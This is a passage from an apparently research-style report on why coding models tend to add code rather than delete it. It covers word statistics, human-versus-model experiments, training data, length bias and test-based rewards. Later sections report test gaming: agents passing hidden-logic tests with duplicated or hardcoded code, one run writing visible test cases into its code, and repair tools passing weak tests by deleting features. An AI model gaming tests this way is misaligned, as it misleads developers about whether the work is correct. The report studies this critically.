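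A second analysis is more relevant to edit requests. It used word vectors, which are lists of numbers calculated so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, verbs such as "change", "modify" and "revise" were closer to "add" and "increase" than to "subtract" and "decrease", by 0.05 on average. The gap was 0.08 for "improve", "enhance" and similar verbs. So a request to improve something may slightly suggest adding to it, even though the request doesn't mention adding.

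Winter and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with sentences like "I suggest we change this by", and compared the probabilities of "adding" and "removing" as the next word. GPT-3 gave "adding" the higher probability, and the preference was stronger after verbs that mean "improve".

This shows that a model can absorb the pattern from text, but predicting a word is a very different task from editing a program. We also can't tell from the word counts whether people habitually neglect removal or just have more occasions to add. Whether models also learn the pattern from collections of code is a separate question.

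### Models with Lego towers, soup and summaries

Santagata and De Nobili gave language models short problems that could be solved by either adding or removing something. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind current ones. In one problem, the model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Both "abba" and "bb" are correct. In another, it had to make two Lego towers, one of five bricks and one of four, the same height.

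The table shows how often three of the models added something, as a share of the answers that the researchers accepted:

| What the answer does | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns "abb" into "abba" | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Adds a brick to the shorter tower | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Adds an ingredient to a ham and cheese sandwich that contains pineapple | 74.6% | 28.3% | 0% |
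| Adds an ingredient to a soup that has 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adds an ingredient to a soup that has 50 | 62.4% | 89.3% | 71.1% |
| Makes its own summary longer when asked to improve it | 1.6% | 40.8% | Not tested |
| Makes somebody else's summary longer when asked to improve it | 38.4% | 39.4% | Not tested |

Santagata and De Nobili report in their abstract a significant preference for adding in all the models they tested, but it depends heavily on the task. Llama 3.1 nearly always removed a brick from the taller tower, and it always took the pineapple out of the sandwich without adding anything. GPT-3.5 and Claude usually shortened summaries, but Mistral 7B, a smaller model, lengthened its own 59.4% of the time and other people's 75.1% of the time.

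Some of the additions are reasonable. A soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning probably would be better with an onion. For "abb", adding and removing take one letter each, so always choosing "abba" is a preference but not a mistake. The Lego prompt, however, specifies "the fewest number of pieces". The researchers accept both answers, but removing a brick leaves eight and adding one makes ten.

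The large number of answers makes the results look more general than they are. Each model typically answered the same prompt 1,000 times, which mostly shows how consistently it responds to one wording. Asking 1,000 people would also show how much people differ. A slightly different Lego prompt might have turned Llama's 1.9% into a majority, or Claude's 100% into a minority.

The sandwich and soup results also don't fit the idea that models overlook removal. GPT-3.5 took the pineapple out of the sandwich in 99% of its answers, but usually put something else in. With 50 ingredients in the soup, Claude removed at least one in 97.5% of its answers, but added another in most of them.

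### People and GPT models on the same tasks

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive...*, gave people and models the same tasks. The first study compared answers from 588 people with 680 answers from GPT-4, released in 2023. One task was a 4 × 4 version of the symmetry grid, written out in text. The other was to edit a 76-word summary of a news article so that its length fell outside a forbidden range.

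The researchers used the forbidden range to control which kind of edit was easier. When the range was 64 to 88 words, cutting and adding took equal effort. When it was 70 to 94, cutting was easier because it took only 7 words, while adding took at least 19. In two further experiments, they kept the effort equal and replaced a neutral verb with "improve".

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2024) give the percentages for GPT-4 in an earlier version of the paper. The table shows the share of additive answers before and after each change:

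| What changed | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: removing became easier than adding | 65.7% → 29.2% | 54.1% → 69.4% |
| Summary: removing became easier than adding | 57.5% → 39.3% | 77.6% → 90.6% |
| Grid: "change" became "improve" | 63.3% → 61.0% | 45.9% → 55.3% |
| Summary: "edit" became "improve" | 65.1% → 73.5% | 76.5% → 96.5% |

When removing was easier, people removed more but GPT-4 added more. Across the four experiments, 57.0% of people's answers and 70.7% of GPT-4's were additive. The word "improve" clearly affected only GPT-4's answers, and only in the summary task, which fits the word statistics from English.

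But GPT-4 failed most of these tasks, making the grid symmetrical in fewer than 4% of its answers in every condition, compared with at least 80% for people. Uhler and colleagues counted an answer as additive if the final grid had more filled boxes than the original, whether or not it was symmetrical. A preference for adding doesn't mean much when the answers hardly ever solve the problem, a doubt the researchers also raise.

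The summary results have a similar weakness. When cutting was easier, 77 of GPT-4's 85 answers were longer than the original, but only 13 of the 85 obeyed the length rule, so at least 64 of the longer answers fell inside the forbidden range. GPT-4 mostly made the summary a bit longer and broke the rule, rather than choosing a laborious way to meet it over an easy one.

With the word "improve", GPT-4 followed the rule in 57 of 85 answers, far more than in any other condition. Only three of the 85 were shorter than the original, so nearly all the successes came from adding. Here, a stronger tendency to add happened to make the model more accurate.

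The second study compared 751 people with 1,080 answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Uhler and colleagues again found that the model added more than people did. But in the summary task, GPT-4o added less when cutting was easier, just as people did. In the grid task, making removal easier didn't change how much it added. So GPT-4's reversal isn't a general feature of language models, and it disappeared within one generation of OpenAI's models. Results from 2024 are an even poorer guide to the models that now write most patches.

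### A similar result need not have a similar cause

If the human explanation, that removal doesn't come to mind, also applies to models, then mentioning removal should make them add less. The palindrome prompt mentioned both adding and removing, in both orders, but the models still almost always turned "abb" into "abba". The grid task described switching boxes off as well as on. When switching boxes off was quicker, people mostly did that, but GPT-4 mostly switched boxes on. Neither experiment included a version without the reminder, so the reminder may still have had some effect. In CanItDelete, explicit instructions to delete made almost no difference, but every task already asked for a deletion, so it also lacked a version without the reminder.

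The human account also implies that more thinking should lead to more removal, because people subtracted less when distracted. Santagata and De Nobili asked the models to give most answers in a single sentence, which left little room to work through alternatives. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Comparing short and long reasoning on the same problems would roughly parallel the cognitive-load experiment, but a model's reasoning text isn't the same as human attention, so even a matching result wouldn't establish the cause.

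Additive bias in code is usually measured by comparing models with people, which is the biggest difficulty for the analogy. The developers who fixed the SWE-bench Verified issues presumably have whatever additive habit people in general have, yet the models left in place code that those developers deleted. If the models had copied the habit faithfully from people, they would have deleted as much as the developers did.

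One possible explanation is that models amplify the human bias. Uhler and colleagues conclude that models can reproduce it and sometimes strengthen it. Another is that the developers had largely overcome the habit in their own projects. Unlike the people in the Lego roof experiment, they knew what they were working on, could find out why a line was there, and would have to maintain whatever they left behind. If so, a model trained on a broad mix of human writing could add more than these developers without adding more than people do on average. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need patches for the same issues from programmers as new to each project as the model is.

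## Do the training data teach models to add?

Training data probably contain more information about adding code than about removing it, but nobody has shown that this is why models keep code that developers delete. A shortage of deletions in human work can't be the whole explanation, because the developers who wrote the reference patches also wrote much of the code that models learn from. If the data are responsible, deletions must be lost somewhere between the developers' work and the model's training.

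Models learn from three kinds of data, which differ in how they represent deletions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text) in huge collections that include finished program files. Some collections also include commits, which are saved changes to a project, usually with a short message. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions from a smaller set of examples and from feedback on its answers.

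### Finished files show only the code that survived

The Stack, a widely used collection of code, contains each file as it was at one point in time. If a programmer replaced the nested loops in `find_duplicates` with a set last year, a copy of the file made today contains only the new version. A model trained on this copy learns from good code, but the copy doesn't include the old loops or show the decision to remove them.

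The model also learns to write a program from beginning to end, so every step makes the text longer. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) contrasts this with how programmers work, which is mainly by editing existing programs.

Many finished files are clean because somebody deleted the leftover code, so they can teach a model what a good edit should produce without necessarily teaching it to pile new code on top of old. But they can't teach it which old lines a particular change makes unnecessary.

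### Programmers delete about 60 lines for every 100 they add

Commit histories do record deletions. *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration* (2017) gives totals for 150 open-source projects and 123 proprietary ones:

| Projects | Lines added | Lines deleted | Deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 48.4 million | 30.2 million | 62 |
| Proprietary | 44.0 million | 26.6 million | 60 |

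Some imbalance is unavoidable. Programmers can delete only lines that somebody has already added, so deletions can't exceed additions over a project's whole history. The totals also count each rewritten line as both an addition and a deletion, so they don't show how often programmers remove code without replacing it. Ebrahimi and colleagues did, however, find enough of these removal-only edits to build CanItDelete entirely from them.

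The balance between added and deleted lines also depends on the purpose of the commit. According to *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* (2021), the median number of added lines is 28 lower for commits meant to improve existing code than for commits in general, and the median number of deleted lines is 2 higher. Bug fixes add and delete fewer lines than commits in general. A model that learned these patterns accurately would remove more code when a user asked it to clean something up.

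Newer histories also contain commits by coding agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the median OpenHands commit adds 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits, and agents' commits also delete fewer lines. The agents may have received more requests for new features. Even so, a model that trains on their commits will see a larger share of additions than one that trains only on human work. *AgentPack* (2025) already collects edits by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent, but its summary of patch sizes combines added and removed lines, so it doesn't show the proportion of each.

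### How filters change the mix of commits

Researchers rarely train on raw histories. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommitPack, a collection of 57.7 million GitHub commits. Each example contains the commit message and a file before and after the commit. The model in *Diff Diffusion* (2026) was trained on an 87-billion-token subset of CommitPack.

CommitPack includes only commits that change a single file. This makes commit messages easier to match to the changes, but it excludes many thorough clean-ups, because a programmer who removes a function often has to remove calls to it in other files. It also excludes large multi-file additions, so the effect on the overall balance between additions and removals is unclear.

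For post-training, Muennighoff and colleagues filtered the collection down to about 700,000 short examples, called CommitPackFT. Its commits lengthen the average file by 31%, from 59.1 to 77.6 words. In the unfiltered collection, the average length barely changes, from 3,269.9 words before the commit to 3,269.8 after it (the paper's figure of 0.7% growth is an arithmetic slip).

Much of the 31% increase in average length may come from new files, which would make it weaker evidence that the examples teach models to add code. The published filters drop every commit that leaves a file empty, but none is listed for commits that start from an empty file. Suppose a quarter of the examples create a new 78-word file, and the rest change a 78-word file without altering its length. The averages would then be 58.5 words before and 78 after, almost exactly the published figures, even though no existing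 file grew.

Cassano and colleagues removed both kinds of example when they made EditPackFT, a stricter subset of the Python part of CommitPackFT. Comparing file lengths before and after each commit in EditPackFT would better test whether edits to existing code tend to add more code than they remove.

Other filters limit the size of a deletion. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) describes a training set made from CommitPack in which no block of changed lines is longer than five lines. This data can teach a model to remove a leftover check, but not to remove a 20-line function in one piece. The filter also excludes large additions.

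These datasets may contain too few useful deletions, but they improve bug fixing. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the StarCoder model on 5,000 examples from CommitPackFT together with general conversations. The share of small bugs it fixed, averaged over six programming languages, rose from 13.4% to 27.0%. Training on the conversations alone gave a significantly lower score in Python, so the commits contributed to the gain. The models in the study had the most difficulty with bugs that required removing excess code.

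### LintSeq: edits that only insert

The clearest case of data that teach only addition is LintSeq, a method that Piterbarg and colleagues developed to turn finished programs into series of edits. It relies on a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. Take this four-line program:

```python
price = 100
tax = price * 0.2
print(price)
print(tax)
```

LintSeq first takes the program apart:

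1. It deletes a random line, say `tax = price * 0.2`.
2. The linter reports that the last line now uses an undefined name, so LintSeq deletes `print(tax)` as well.
3. It deletes another random line, say `price = 100`. That breaks `print(price)`, which also goes, and the program is empty.

LintSeq then reverses the order and records the difference between each version and the next. The first edit inserts `price = 100` and `print(price)` into an empty file. The second inserts the other two lines:

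```diff
 price = 100
+tax = price * 0.2
 print(price)
+print(tax)
```

Every deletion in the first phase becomes an insertion in the training data. The data contain no deletions, and every inserted line stays in the final program.

Piterbarg and colleagues applied the method to about 88,900 programs and trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the results. These models mostly matched or beat models trained on the same programs in their ordinary form. The smallest solved 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 9.1% for its counterpart. But these tests involve writing new programs, so they don't measure whether a model can delete code.

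The LintSeq paper acknowledges that a model trained only on LintSeq edits can't be used for editing tasks that involve deletion. It suggests mixing in human commits or using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to delete. Training on LintSeq's deletions in their original order wouldn't solve the problem, because LintSeq picks lines at random from working programs, so a model would learn to remove code that the program still needs.

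LintSeq shows that some training data contain only edits that add code, but it does not show that such data cause additive bias in commercial models, whose developers publish little about their training data.

### Does a preference for longer answers carry over to code?

Many models also learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

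Reinforcement learning from human feedback can favour longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied it in three settings and found that scores improved largely because answers became longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the training's benefit. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which learn a bias towards length from the preference data.

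This could affect code. Suppose a user reports a crash and gets two possible fixes. One deletes the obsolete line that causes it, while the other keeps the line and adds a check, a default value and a comment. A person who compares them quickly may prefer the second because it seems more thorough. If this happens often, the reward model will learn to score extra code higher.

A preference for longer answers could also favour deleting code, depending on what the model submits. A deletion shortens the answer if the model returns the whole function, but lengthens it if the model returns a patch, because the patch includes the deleted lines. In the duplicate-records example, a preference for long patches would therefore favour the set over the cache. The model could also make its answer longer by explaining more, without changing the code.

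No study seems to have measured this effect on code itself. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code, Kadam (2026) considers length bias a plausible cause of verbose code but notes that the research on that bias didn't examine code quality directly.

The indirect evidence is mixed. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder on a dataset with many short answers, it gave overly short explanations of code, so models can learn answer length from their training examples. But when Santagata and De Nobili asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to improve summaries, the models usually shortened them, whereas a general preference for length would have led to longer ones.

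### Adding deletion examples to the training data

Only one experiment has directly tested the effect of deletion data. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with the same settings, once on an existing mixture of 15.9 billion tokens of code data and once on the same mixture plus 12,821 deletion examples, about 0.7% of the total.

Two other models wrote the answers in these examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 10,000 of them, each in response to a file and a request to delete something, and the researchers kept only answers that passed the same kind of automatic check as in CanItDelete. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote the other 2,821 as a coding agent working on whole projects. Its tasks came from commits that only deleted Python code, in at least two files, and the researchers kept its solutions if they passed newly written tests.

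| Result | Original mixture | With deletion examples | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: success | 6.5% | 13.7% | +7.2 |
| CanItDelete: some target code left | 80.4% | 66.5% | −13.9 |
| CanItDelete: all target code gone, but edit invalid | 13.1% | 19.8% | +6.7 |
| Of which over-deletion | 10.6% | 16.8% | +6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% | +5.3 |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% | +1.4 |
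| EditBench | 39.3% | 39.1% | −0.2 |

CanItEdit and EditBench both test edits that follow a written instruction, and neither focuses on deletion.

The model completed far more deletions, but only about half of the improvement turned into correct edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't yet teach the model where to stop. Over-deletion also rose, but this is less alarming because a model that completes more deletions has more chances to delete too much. Among the edits that removed all the target code, over-deletion fell from 54% to 50%, and the share of valid edits rose from 33% to 41%.

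### What the pilot can show about the cause

Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a small amount of extra data can make a weak model complete more of the deletions it is asked to make. It doesn't establish their broader suggestion that deletion is "undertrained rather than intrinsic", because extra practice could help whatever caused the original weakness. The model might have seen too few deletions, learned from test-based rewards that guards are safe, or been poor at reproducing a long file with a few parts missing. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report how many deletions the original training mixture contained, so it isn't clear that there was a shortage.

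The differences could also partly reflect chance, because each mixture had only one training run. The published scores are averages of three rounds of testing, with no measure of how much the rounds varied. Treating each task as an independent draw gives a rough standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of 4 points for incomplete deletion and 3 points for SWE-bench Verified. The 13.9-point drop in incomplete deletion is more than three times its standard error, but the 5.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is less than twice its own. The comparison is more precise than this estimate implies because both models were tested on the same tasks, but the estimate also leaves out the variation between otherwise identical training runs, which can produce somewhat different models.

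The SWE-bench gain could also come from better agent skills. The 2,821 project-level examples show a stronger model navigating a project, editing files and passing tests, all of which SWE-bench requires. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that a deletion-specific effect would raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, where most developer patches delete something, and leave CanItEdit and EditBench nearly unchanged. Better agent skills would produce the same pattern, because only SWE-bench involves working through a whole project.

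A third training run with the same number of examples from the same two models, but without deletions, would help separate these explanations. Ebrahimi and colleagues could also compare deletion recall in the two models' SWE-bench patches. Nearly all the new training examples ask for a deletion, whereas most bug reports don't, so higher recall would suggest that the model had learned to choose deletion as well as carry it out.

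It is also uncertain whether stronger models would benefit. The 7B model left some of the target code in place in 80% of tasks before the extra training, compared with 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since GPT-5.6 Sol more often fails by deleting too much, more practice at deleting could make it worse.

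## Why do test-based rewards make deleting code riskier than adding it?

Tests often check that existing features still work but rarely check that old code is gone, so a model that deletes code can lose a reward it would have earned by adding a guard. Nobody seems to have compared a model's edits before and after training on such rewards, so it isn't known whether the training has taught models to keep code. Weak tests can also reward deletion, and some older program-repair tools passed them mainly by deleting features.

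### How tests turn an edit into a reward

In reinforcement learning on code, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from the two groups of tests that SWE-bench uses, those that must start passing and those that must keep passing. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

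Suppose a model has to speed up `find_duplicates`, and the project has an old test that gives the function two empty records, even though the loading step never lets empty records through. If the model switches to a set and also deletes the check for empty records, it fails that test and gets a reward of 0, whereas it gets 1 if it keeps the check. Without the old test, it gets 1 either way, so deleting the check never increases its reward.

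A guard usually changes the program's behavior for fewer inputs than a deletion does, though it can also break an old test if its condition catches inputs it shouldn't.

### An illustrative model

The following model uses made-up numbers. Suppose a model can fix a bug by deleting the old logic or by adding a guard around it, and either approach resolves the issue 80% of the time. In 10% of those cases the deletion breaks an old test, and in 2% the guard does. The expected rewards are

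deletion: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

guard: 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784

The guard's average reward is only 0.064 higher, but training can turn a small difference into a strong preference. Many training methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, training that fully optimises this objective multiplies the odds of choosing the guard by e^(0.064/β). With β = 0.05, a model that initially chose each edit half the time would choose the guard 78% of the time after training.

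Now suppose the tests sometimes catch retained code. Let q be the share of otherwise successful guards that fail a test because the old logic is still there. The guard's expected reward falls to 0.784 × (1 − q), which is lower than 0.72 once q exceeds about 8.2%. In general, if deletion breaks a share d of successful fixes and a guard breaks a share g, deletion wins when

q > (d − g) / (1 − g)

The 80% success rate cancels out. If deletion broke old tests in 30% of cases instead of 10%, the threshold would rise to 28.6%.

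The assumption that both edits resolve the issue equally often may be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, Delete-and-Replace patches passed more often than Guard-and-Go patches, although the models may have used the two strategies on different kinds of task. A coding agent can also lower the risk of deleting code by running the project's tests before it submits a patch and fixing any failures the deletion caused.

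### What happened when tests checked for removal

Ebrahimi and colleagues added a removal check to some SWE-bench Verified tasks to find out how many passing patches keep old code. They started with 69 tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the developer patch, and grouped the deleted lines into units, such as a condition, a function or a complete `if` block. A scoring rule chose the most important unit in each task as the target. It scored removed control flow highly, for example, and gave a negative score to an import removed on its own, because that is usually just cleanup after another deletion.

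For each target, the researchers wrote a test that fails if the code is still in the source file. They kept a task only if the test failed on the original code and passed after the developer patch, which left 34 tasks. Four models attempted each one:

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also removed the target |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
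| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
| All attempts | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 of 136 (41.9%) |

If the original tests had been the reward, all 86 passing patches would have earned the same, including the 29 that kept the target.

These tasks aren't typical of SWE-bench Verified, because the researchers chose tasks with a lot of deletion. They also set aside 24 tasks whose existing tests already covered the target, so the drop from 63.2% to 41.9% doesn't show how often tests miss leftover code in general.

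The 24 excluded tasks could count against the argument that tests favour guards, depending on what "covered" means, which the paper doesn't specify. If it means that a test fails when the code stays, existing tests catch leftover code in 24 of the 63 tasks with a usable target, or 38%. That is far above the 8.2% threshold in the illustrative model, so rewards on these tasks would favour deletion on average. If it means only that a test runs the code, the figure could be much lower.

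### The checks read source text, not behaviour

The removal checks compare lines of text without running the program. They avoid trouble with databases and settings, and they can detect a branch that no input reaches, which ordinary behavioural tests can't. But they can also reject good patches and accept bad ones.

In the report-heading example, the developer deleted the line `text = text.title()`. A model could replace that line with this one:

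```python
text = text if any(word.isupper() for word in text.split()) else text.title()
```

The old line is gone, so a check that its exact text has been removed would pass, even though the old logic still runs for most headings. The guard that left "iPhone sales" alone and still capitalised "budget report" would fail the same check, although it is arguably a better fix than the developer's.

Such errors matter more in a reward than in a one-off measurement, because training could teach a model to reword old code instead of deleting it. *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which introduced one of the instructed-editing benchmarks from the training experiment, calls tests that match patterns in the source code undesirable. Its developers first had a coding agent write the tests, but the agent often wrote tests that matched source text, even though it was told not to.

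Even so, some of the finished tests work this way. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) describes a task whose test checks for the text `traceback.format_exc()`. The test rejects a patch that records the same error details through the `exc_info=True` option of Python's logging library, the recommended method.

### What audits of tests have found

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that the median problem in EDIT-Bench has four tests, which run only 40% of the file, and that 56% of the tests check only the edited code. In one task, the model has to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count those layers, so a model that also changes the size of the network's filters still passes.

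Gaps like this let unnecessary code go unpenalized, along with unnecessary deletions outside the tested region. The asymmetry in the illustrative model therefore requires good tests of existing behaviour. CanItEdit comes closer to that, with a median of 13 tests that run nearly every line.

Other evidence confirms that passing patches can contain unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs that changed far more code than the known fix. Of the repairs they could classify, 82.3% included unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternatives to the known fix.

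The best-known audit found mostly the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demand particular implementation details. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
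- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. One issue describes a single fault in a SymPy function, while the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous problems.

Leftover code survives because tests accept too much, whereas these tests reject correct patches, but they could still favour additions indirectly. A test that calls an internal function by name will fail if a model merges that function into another, but not if the model adds code next to it. Tests for unrequested behaviour can also reward a model for adding more than the issue asks for. OpenAI didn't measure either effect. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were unusually hard for o3.

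OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the developer patches. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote code that one developer patch deletes from Astropy, an astronomy library. If models remember which lines the developers removed, SWE-bench Verified may understate how often models leave old code in unfamiliar projects.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A review led by AI agents identified this as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The audit doesn't show how common it is for complete fixes to leave redundant code behind, because this category doesn't include them.

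### An unused library with a perfect score

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show that code can get a near-perfect test score and still contain a lot of dead code. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web framework. The 222 tests operate a demo page that is supposed to use the library.

In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read them. Eleven of these runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

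In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the demo page had its own code for features such as sorting, and the library's version was either unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed after the same change.

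The agents built everything from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how they treat existing code. But the instructions called for reusable parts instead of a single demo, and code with duplicated logic still got full marks on the tests.

### Kali: passing tests by deleting features

Tests do not always favour adding code. In the 2010s, some automatic repair tools, which made small changes to a faulty program until it passed its tests, deleted code instead. One of these tools, GenProg, could copy, replace or delete statements, and its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

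*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that the patch generator GenProg had produced correct patches for only two bugs. Some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right. Even among the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion of functionality. Some patches from GenProg and two similar tools removed useful features or introduced security holes.

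Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the three earlier tools. The researchers also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and tests that exposed the bad patches. This time, GenProg produced no patches.

Kali can remove functionality by deleting a line or block, but it can also do so without deleting code, by forcing a condition to be always true or false or by inserting an early `return`. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from PHP, a programming language. The developers deleted an `if` statement, while Kali added `&& !(1)` to its condition so that the code inside could never run. The two programs behave identically,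 so no test of behaviour can score the developers' cleaner version higher.

Ginelli and colleagues ran a Java version of Kali, which tries to repair programs by removing functionality, on 1,918 failed builds, each with exactly one failing or crashing test. It found a passing patch for 52 of them (2.7%). Removing functionality therefore rarely makes these projects' tests pass, although many of the bugs probably needed new code anyway.

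The successful patches often relied on a gap in the tests. In one build, a test crashed because the program saved a record under an unexpected ID. The tool deleted the line that stores the ID, and the test passed because it never checked whether the record had one. In another, a test checked a "priority" value only if that value was present, so the test passed once the tool deleted the line that adds it.

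### Which tests favour which edit

Tests favour whichever edit has the fewest ways to fail, and that depends on what they check:

| What the tests check | Edit with the advantage |
|---|---|
| Existing behaviour in detail, but not leftover code | Adding a guard |
| The reported failure, but little of the existing behaviour | Either a guard or deleting the faulty feature |
| Other inputs that the old logic handles wrongly | Removing or restructuring the old logic |
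| Speed on large inputs | Restructuring |
| Whether the old lines are still in the source | Deleting or rewording them |

Tests with other inputs are probably the most useful remedy because they check behaviour and still penalise a narrow special case. For example, the guard that exempts only words entirely in capitals would fail a test with "iPhone sales".

Patches that pass one set of tests often fail another. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed automatically generated tests, and 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents and could see only some of the test cases. Eleven runs that scored at least 90 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, and one of them had the visible cases written directly into its code.

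### No study compares edits before and after this training

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that test-based scoring helps sustain additive bias because it accepts Guard-and-Go patches. Their training experiment doesn't test this idea, since the model learned from worked examples of deletion instead of rewards. *Building to the Test* compares agents with and without access to tests, but it uses the same models in both conditions.

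Some indirect evidence suggests that rewards aren't the whole cause. GPT-3's preference for "adding" over "removing" dates from before this kind of training was common. Newer OpenAI models also leave less code behind in CanItDelete than older ones, although they have presumably had more training on tests. But models are explicitly told to delete code in that benchmark, so it may not reveal a habit of adding guards.

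Researchers could check whether test-based rewards cause additive bias by training two copies of an open-weight model on the same bug-fixing tasks. One copy would be rewarded for passing ordinary tests, and the other would also have to pass tests that catch logic left in when it should have been removed. They would then give both copies and the original model new bug reports that don't mention deletion. If only the copy trained on ordinary tests added more guards than the original, the reward would be a likely cause.

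## How does the edit format shape the change?

In some edit formats, a model has to write less to put a guard around old code than to delete it, and switching formats can greatly change how often a model's edits succeed. But no experiment seems to have varied only the format and counted how often the same model adds, deletes or restructures code. The indirect evidence suggests that the format isn't the main reason models keep old code.

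### One deletion in five formats

An edit format is the form a model must use to express a change so that a tool can apply it to the file. In the report-heading example, the developer deleted the line `text = text.title()`. A model can express that deletion in at least five ways.

In the whole-file format, the model writes out the complete new file, and the tool overwrites the old one:

```python
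def format_heading(text):
    text = text.strip()
    return text
```

A search-and-replace block contains the old text and the new text. For a deletion, the new text is empty:

```text
SEARCH
    text = text.title()
REPLACE WITH
    (nothing)
```

In OpenCode, a coding agent whose tool descriptions appear in *AT-AT* (2026), an edit fails if the text the model quotes for replacement isn't in the file or appears in several places.

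A unified diff is a patch that includes a few unchanged lines for context. The numbers at the top mean that four lines, starting at line 1, become three:

```diff
@@ -1,4 +1,3 @@
 def format_heading(text):
     text = text.strip()
-    text = text.title()
     return text
```

A line-numbered command doesn't repeat any code:

```text
delete lines 3-3
```

Finally, the model can write a sketch that leaves out most of the file, and a second model merges it with the original. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) describes a system in which a large model writes the sketch and a smaller one merges it. A sketch of this deletion might be:

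```python
# ... existing code ...
def format_heading(text):
    text = text.strip()
    return text
# ... existing code ...
```

This sketch doesn't mark the deletion, so the second model has to infer that the missing line should be removed. If it treats the line as unchanged code left out for brevity, it keeps the line in the file.

### Deleting 30 lines or guarding them

Suppose a 400-line file contains 30 obsolete lines in one block. A model can delete them, or it can add a two-line guard just before them that returns early, so the reported case never reaches the old code. The table shows roughly how many lines the model has to write. The counts are based on a search-and-replace block that quotes three lines to show where the guard goes, and a diff or sketch with three lines of context on each side of the change.

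| Format | Delete the block | Add the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 370 | 402 |
| Search-and-replace | 30 | 8 |
| Unified diff | 36 | 8 |
| Line-numbered command | 1 | 3 |
| Sketch | 8 | 10 |

Only with search-and-replace and unified diffs does adding a guard take fewer lines than deleting the old block, because the model has to copy every line it deletes. But in Python, a guard that wraps the block in an `if` requires indenting all 30 lines, so a search-and-replace edit would need about 61 lines, twice as many as the deletion.

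Copying also creates a chance of error. As an illustration, suppose that a model copies each line exactly with probability 0.995, and that errors on different lines are independent. The chance that the whole quotation matches is then

deletion: 0.995³⁰ ≈ 86%

guard: 0.995³ ≈ 98.5%

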